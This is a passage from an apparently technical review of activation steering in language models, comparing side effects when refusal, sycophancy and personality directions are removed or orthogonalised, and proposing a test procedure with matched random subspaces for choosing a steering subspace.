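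As a control, the team removed random planes from activations on the refusal data. The effects were 147 to 319 times smaller than those of removing the extracted planes. The random planes had the same rank as the extracted ones, but removing them did not change the activations by the same amount. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a random plane from an activation of length 100 changes it by only about 2.2, while removing a plane that holds 10% of the squared length would change it by about 32. Some of the gap in effects may therefore come from the size of the change.

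### How well geometry predicts the effects

On the refusal data, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.21 in Mistral 7B and 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B. Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend. For the three smaller models, correlations calculated from the published sycophancy figures, which cover 20 ordered pairs of categories per model, are about 0.53 for Llama, zero for Mistral and −0.35 for Gemma. Overlap is therefore a weak guide to the size of the effect. One reason may be that Sharma and colleagues computed overlap after projecting out the decision subspace, but the planes they removed could still contain part of that subspace.

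Steering towards behaviour A can increase behaviour B even when steering towards B decreases A. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, both effects were significant for many pairs of behaviours, and they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of those pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure cannot predict this difference because it gives the same value for both orders. The best measure of similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

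Sharma and colleagues propose that a plane has larger side effects when it lies close to the decision subspace. The next table gives the smallest principal angle between each sycophancy plane and the decision subspace, followed by the average size of the change in the other four categories.

| Plane removed | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 17°, 3.3 | 47°, 1.5 | 80°, 5.0 |
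| History | 17°, 3.4 | 74°, 2.3 | 74°, 2.5 |
| Maths | 11°, 6.5 | 79°, 3.2 | 61°, 8.1 |
| Science | 8°, 6.1 | 72°, 0.6 | 81°, 5.8 |
| Opinion | 32°, 1.5 | 44°, 7.5 | 72°, 8.4 |

The proposal fits the Llama results well. In Gemma, the geography and opinion planes are about equally close to the decision subspace, but removing the opinion plane has five times the effect of removing the geography plane. For the larger models, one part of the paper's appendix even reports stronger effects at larger angles. Closeness to the decision could plausibly explain some of the asymmetry, but it doesn't reliably rank the planes by effect.

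### Side effects at higher ranks

Sharma and colleagues also varied the rank, for refusal in Gemma 2 9B at one layer:

| Rank | Change in own category | Average change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

They chose rank 2 because a single direction had a weak effect on its own category. But the single direction was the most selective, and adding a third dimension increased only the side effects. Removing only part of the component in a plane did not improve selectivity. For one category in Llama 3 8B, removing the full component changed the category's own margin by 2.20 and the most affected other margin by 2.50, while removing a tenth of it changed them by 0.17 and 0.20. These comparisons are too narrow to settle the best rank in general, but they support the earlier recommendation to start with one direction.

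### Making personality directions orthogonal

If overlap between directions causes side effects, making the directions orthogonal should reduce those effects. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested this with the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. The researchers steered each model towards and away from each trait, asked it interview questions based on a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They measured each effect as the score when steering towards the trait minus the score when steering away from it, so the largest possible effect is 4.

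They compared the original directions with five ways of reducing their overlap. The strictest was symmetric orthogonalisation, which turns all the directions as little as possible until every pair is at right angles. These are the results for Llama, with the most affected other trait in brackets:

| Trait steered | Own effect, original | Largest other effect, original | Own effect, orthogonal | Largest other effect, orthogonal |
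|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the directions orthogonal reduced the average size of the largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. In Ministral, the neuroticism direction had little effect even on neuroticism, at 0.7 before orthogonalisation and about 0.1 after.

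Fluency was also lower with the modified directions. For openness in Llama, it fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards the trait, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering away. The higher score in each pair came from an earlier study by the same group, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the drop.

The steering was strong enough to push many scores close to their limits, which could hide a modest improvement in selectivity. Each published average also appears to cover only eight to ten replies, so differences of a few tenths may be chance. Repeating the test with weaker steering and more questions would show more clearly whether orthogonal directions help.

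### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

Symmetric orthogonalisation makes the new directions orthogonal to one another, but not to the original ones. Suppose the original directions for traits A and B are 60° apart. The method turns each outwards by 15°, so the new directions are 90° apart. The new direction for A is then 75° from the original direction for B, a cosine similarity of 0.26. If the model uses the original direction for B, steering along the new direction for A still changes trait B.

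Greedy orthogonalisation keeps one direction unchanged and removes from each later direction its components along the earlier ones. For agreeableness in Llama, this was much more selective than symmetric orthogonalisation. It still changed agreeableness by 2.7 points, but changed conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism by only 0.7, 0.7 and −1.0, compared with 2.8, 2.4 and −3.1 for the symmetric method.

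The greedy method reversed the effects of the conscientiousness and extraversion directions on their own traits, to −3.0 and −3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the method processes the traits. A sign convention in the software may be a better explanation, because removing shared parts from a direction can't reverse it. Bhandari and colleagues also report that one direction retained −1.00 of its original signal, which would mean an exact reversal.

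Steering one behaviour can affect another even when their directions are orthogonal, because later layers can combine the two. Suppose behaviour A's direction is (1, 0) and behaviour B's is (0, 1) at the steered layer, and later layers turn an activation (x, y) into (x, 0.5x + y). The first number then determines how strongly the output expresses A, and the second determines how strongly it expresses B. Adding (1, 0) raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, while adding (0, 1) raises B by 1 and leaves A unchanged. To raise A by 1 without changing B, one would have to add (1, −0.5), which has a cosine similarity of −0.45 with B's direction. Controlling behaviours independently can therefore require directions that are not orthogonal.

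*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses this idea to predict side effects. The researchers use ordinary text to fit a matrix M that predicts an activation four or five layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted side effect of steering along v is rᵀMv. The largest 10% of predictions by magnitude had the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes.

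Some behaviours may also rely on the same computation. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two behaviours: giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and correcting a wrong one because the user supplies evidence. Across four models and four datasets, the directions for these behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. The similarity may partly reflect the presence of a second message, since the team computed both directions by subtracting activations recorded without one.

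Ma and colleagues then removed each direction's component along the other. They counted a steering setting as selective if it did not make the model yield more often and improved the model's response to evidence in both formats they tested. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Orthogonalisation helps more clearly when a researcher adds several directions at once, because otherwise the component they share adds up. Three vectors of length one with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8 have a sum of length 2.8, whereas three orthogonal ones have a sum of length 1.7. *GEMS* (2026) combined three directions with similarities of 0.74 to 0.87, and activations at one layer moved about 2.3 times as far from normal without orthogonalisation as with it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026)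 instead learns each new direction from activations that earlier vectors have steered, and reports that this improves control of several traits together.

### Choosing among candidate subspaces

Geometry can help to narrow the candidates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along directions for other features. If steering changes h to x, this is

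(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

They estimate Σ from ordinary activations as the average of hhᵀ. If Σ = diag(9, 0.25), moving one unit along the first axis costs 9, but moving one unit along the second costs 0.25. Two changes of equal length can therefore have very different costs. This estimate assumes that the directions in which activations are usually large matter most, so the final choice still requires tests of behaviour:

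1. **List the other behaviours before testing.** Include close relatives of the target that should survive, such as justified corrections when the target is sycophancy. Also include reply length, unrelated behaviours and general ability.
2. **Set a limit for each loss, including loss of fluency.** Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, allowed losses of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three ability tests and required the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit.
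3. **Tune the strength of each candidate on validation prompts, within these limits.** If no setting is good enough, leave the model unsteered.
4. **Repeat the test with random subspaces of the same rank and size of change.** For removal, draw them from the main principal components of ordinary activations and keep those that remove a similar length.
5. **Fix the best candidate and test it on new prompts.** Raj found that only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had a reliable target effect and stayed within a 1-point limit on new questions. At a 3-point limit, 72.7% did. Some also damaged abilities that the three tests did not cover.

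Vectors of equal length can change the output by different amounts, so in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) scaled random vectors to change the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts as much as the steering vector did. Their vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B changed the logit difference by 4.23 on average. The 95th percentile was 2.35 for unrestricted random directions, but 3.84 for random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations. This supports the earlier advice to draw random controls from the spread of real activations.

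For example, suppose three candidates for reducing sycophancy give these results, in percentage points except for fluency, which has a scale from 0 to 2:

| Candidate | Fall in sycophancy | Fall in justified corrections | Loss of fluency | Fall in sycophancy from matched random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 18 | 2 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Rank 2 | 25 | 12 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Rank 4 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 | 22 |

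With limits of 3 points for corrections and 0.1 for fluency, the rank-2 subspace fails at this strength, though it might pass at a lower one. The rank-4 subspace stays within the limits, but random subspaces reduce sycophancy almost as much, so most of its effect probably comes from general disruption. The rank-1 subspace is the best choice, even though its total effect is the smallest.
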